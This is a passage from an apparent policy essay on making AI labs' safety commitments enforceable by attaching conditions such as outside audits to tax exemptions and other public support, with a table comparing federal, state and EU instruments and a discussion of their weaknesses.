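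Governments could make some of these promises enforceable. Texas, for example, could amend its law so that any lab registering for the sales tax exemption must sign a contract that includes the accord's commitment to outside audits. Anthropic would find it awkward to object, because its chief executive has already accepted that commitment. The state would still need to specify who may conduct the audits and what they must test.

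### Comparing the options

The table compares these options with a lab's signature on a support agreement.

| Option | Who is bound | Legal force | Labs that own their data centers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14141 | Companies that signed with the departments | A lease or contract; Trump revoked the order | Covered on federal sites only | Set mainly by the lease |
| Expanded tax credit with AI terms | Whoever claims it, plus any lab required to sign | Needs an act of Congress | Covered if they claim it | Repayment of the credit |
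| Conditional access to chips | Labs and countries that want advanced chips | Needs new laws and a treaty | Covered | No further chips |
| Moratorium bill | Data center builders first; labs after later laws | None unless enacted | Covered | Halted construction and refused permits |
| SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold | Law in force | Covered | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Takes effect January 2027 | Covered | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
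| EU AI Act | Providers offering models in the EU | Law in force | Covered | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Voluntary | Covered | None |

If an agency already has the power to add a condition to public support, that condition can take effect sooner than a statute. Louisiana wrote the new terms for its tax exemption in under five months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and developers' duties under it begin about a year and a half later.

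A government also has bargaining power before it signs, because while computing power is scarce, a delay can cost a lab far more than the tax break is worth. In return for support, a lab can agree to give evaluators early access to a model or open its training records, even where no general law requires either. If the lab later refuses, the government can sue for breach of contract without first proving that the model caused harm.

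However, a lab can decline the support. Microsoft has stopped seeking local tax breaks, and a lab with enough money could do the same to avoid an AI condition. Google or Meta would not be bound by the condition at any data center it built without public help. A lab could not avoid a general law this way, which is why Congress regulated airlines directly in the Air Carrier Access Act instead of relying on airport leases.

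Conditions on support are also easy to change for political reasons. Trump removed Biden's lease terms without a vote in Congress, and his administration added immigration conditions to airport grants. A future president or governor could use an AI condition to reward friendly labs or demand changes to a chatbot's political answers. Local officials might drop the condition to win a data center campus. Statutes can be politically motivated too, but changing one takes a public vote by legislators.

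The weakest part of the case is the connection between the support and the condition. A sales tax exemption for servers has little to do with whether a lab should release a model, particularly one it trained mostly in another state. A security condition is easier to justify, because a state that helps pay for a data center has an obvious interest in preventing the theft of a dangerous model stored there.
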